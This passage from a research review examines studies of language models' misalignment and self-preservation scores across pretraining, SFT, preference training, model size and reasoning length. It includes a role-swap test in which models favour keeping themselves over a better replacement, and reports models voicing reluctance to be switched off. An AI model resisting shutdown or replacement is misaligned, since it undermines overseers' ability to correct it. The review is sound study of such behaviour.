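The model trained with extra text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining started with a higher misalignment rate than the ordinary model but finished with a much lower one, a result that needs replication. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to suppress. However, this model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the last part of pretraining, although the share of text about misaligned AI had not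 changed. Midtraining also introduced multiple-choice questions, so the rate might have dropped because the model understood the format better.

Comparisons with other developers' models show that size does little to determine the score. With the AI assistant prompt, the chat-tuned Llama-2 7B chose the misaligned action on 29.6% of the questions, OLMo-2 7B on 13.0% and OLMo-3 7B on 13.6%. Tice and colleagues' ordinary model scored 41.0%, even though it is almost the same size as OLMo-3 7B and they closely followed that model's SFT and DPO recipe. The 27-point gap could come from the pretraining text, the RL stage that Tice and colleagues left out, or OLMo-3's greater ability.

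### SFT and preference training on political questions

Bhatia and colleagues found that the political stances they tracked changed mostly during SFT. They did not ask about shutdown, but their results also show that a single base model can lead to very different chat-tuned models. The Llama model that became much more neutral on immigration went through SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. After SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the same base model's probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, and its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

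A researcher who compared this base model with only one of its chat-tuned versions would attribute an effect of the particular dataset to chat tuning in general. The contrast probably arises because the chatbot behind WildChat often declined to take sides. Similarly, SFT data in which an assistant says it has no wish to survive could lower a survival score before any preference training.

Preference training had less effect because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets took nearly the same stances. This fits Shapira and colleagues' condition, which depends on a difference in reward. Bhatia and colleagues describe the later changes as minimal, but with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.27.

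With PPO, the only one of the three methods that uses a separate reward model as RLHF does, eight of the nine tabulated stance probabilities came close to their most extreme value after about a fifth of the training. The remaining steps added little, so this result does not show a steady rise with more RLHF, although the KL penalty could have stopped further movement. The measure also treats a stance as settled once it is within the 95% interval of its extreme value, so noisier scores appear to settle sooner.

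### A test that swaps the model's role

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested each model without asking about its wishes. They gave it the benchmark scores of an AI system in use and of a proposed replacement with a higher average, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the replacement.

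The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system, but recommends switching when it plays the replacement. A model that always switches scores zero, as does one that always considers the improvement too small to justify switching. A model that answered at random would score 25% and make the opposite reversal equally often, but Migliarini and colleagues found this reversal extremely rare.

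The study tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, and 13 had a rate above 40%. All 23 were assistant or reasoning models, with no base versions for comparison, so the results cannot show what assistant training added. The rates allow some size comparisons within model families. Developers have not published the sizes of the Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 models, so the table uses their product tiers instead.

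| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 66.2% (8B) | 28.5% (70B) |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 85.6% (8B) | 76.6% (30B) |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 41.6% (8B) | 33.2% (30B) |
| gpt-oss | 54.8% (20B) | 51.5% (120B) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 42.1% (Flash-Lite) | 26.7% (Flash) |
| Claude 4.5 | 13.8% (Haiku) | 3.5% (Sonnet) |
| GPT-5 | 28.5% (Nano) | 46.2% (Mini) |

The larger model has the lower rate in six of the seven comparisons, whereas Perez and colleagues reported higher rates in larger models. This is weak evidence, because even if size had no effect, at least six of seven independent comparisons would point the same way one time in eight. Some rows also compare models that differ in training. For example, the two Llama models belong to different releases, and GPT-5 Mini reasons before it answers but Nano does not.

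General ability does not predict the self-preservation rate either. Migliarini and colleagues list each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the correlation between these scores and the rate works out to −0.22. With 23 models, a correlation that small is compatible with no relationship.

Differences in training had a much clearer effect. The ordinary assistant version of Qwen3-30B had a rate of 76.6% and the reasoning version 33.2%, and the paper describes the two as sharing the same base model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and its successor, GPT-5.2, 61.3%, although their GPQA scores were fairly close. Some models' results also varied when the test was repeated, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the Qwen3-30B reasoning version. These repeats sampled new answers from the same weights, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

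It is unclear how much the benchmark measures self-preservation. A model told that it is the replacement may interpret the prompt as an instruction to argue for that side. If it argues for its assigned side in both roles, it will have a high rate even if it gives no weight to its own survival. The framing of the scenario clearly affected the rate, which fell when the replacement was described as a continuation of the same system and rose when it was described as a competitor. Both results are consistent with self-preservation, but also with a model that argues harder for its assigned side when the prompt describes a rival.

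### Survival questions and longer reasoning

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) varied how long models reasoned before answering the 2022 paper's human-written survival questions. Claude Sonnet 4's willingness to be switched off fell from 60% without reasoning to 47% with the longest reasoning. OpenAI o3's rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at 71–72%.

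Each model's weights were fixed, so neither size nor RLHF can explain Sonnet 4's 13-point shift. Comparing a base model that answers at once with a chat-tuned model that reasons first would mix the effect of reasoning with any effect of training.

Sonnet 4's written reasoning changed along with its answers. Without extended reasoning, it usually replied that it had no sense of self-preservation. With more room to reason, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting and helping people, while questioning whether that reluctance was real or simulated. Longer reasoning may bring out a preference that short answers leave unstated. The model may also use the extra text to develop the character of a thoughtful AI, then answer as that character would.

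Gema and colleagues tested several models on 15 safety-related question sets from the 2022 paper and focused on survival because it showed the clearest pattern, so the result is subject to selection bias. Most of the other trends were flat or noisy, and Sonnet 4 was the only model whose willingness to be switched off fell consistently. With so many combinations of model and question set, a few apparent trends would arise by chance. The 13-point drop is larger than most chance trends, but it needs confirmation on new questions.

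Reasoning had the opposite effect on the role-swap test, where gpt-oss-20b's self-preservation rate fell from 69.8% at its low reasoning setting to 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. Longer reasoning may help a model check that the benchmark figures do not depend on its role, whereas a question about its feelings has no such figures to check. The two studies also used different models, so neither result predicts how reasoning would affect another model on the other test.

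### Answers that training may have taught

Migliarini and colleagues built their test around the argument that RLHF teaches models to deny wanting to survive, so a low score on direct questions may reflect training on what to say about the subject. If so, a drop in score from a base model to its chat-tuned version would show that the training worked on such questions, but it would show little about what the model would choose in a less familiar situation.

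Direct training can move these scores a long way. Panickssery and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice survival questions and had GPT-4 rate its written answers for survival instinct on a scale up to 10. The average rating was 4.75 before training. It rose to 8.86 after SFT on the self-preserving answers and fell to 0 after SFT on the opposite ones. Training on a thousand such examples took about ten minutes on two GPUs.

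Both groups tested DeepSeek R1, so its results provide some evidence for the objection. R1 accepted being switched off on about 71% of the direct questions, but its recommendation changed with its role in 49.4% of the role-swap scenarios. If the role-swap test measures self-preservation, R1's direct answers understate it. But the two results don't conflict if the test mainly measures how readily a model argues for its assigned side.

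Some low scores are still meaningful despite this objection. In Tice and colleagues' study, the added text about aligned AI covered situations from the article questions but none from the 1,503 textbook questions. The base model's misalignment rate on the textbook questions still fell from 40% to 6%. The added text therefore changed answers about situations it did not cover, though only on other two-option questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate on the role-swap test, 3.5%, and Migliarini and colleagues attribute this to its safety training. If they are right, such training can affect more than direct denials.

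The objection also applies to base models, because the same study found that about 1% of the training text was enough to change a model's answers greatly before any assistant training. The 2022 questions have been public for years, along with many discussions of how an AI should answer them. The training text of a base model released in 2025 or 2026 may include both, so its score may not match that of a 2022 base model of the same size. Repeating the test on pairs whose pretraining text predates the 2022 paper would avoid this problem. Comparing their base models with newer ones of similar size would show roughly how much the later text matters.
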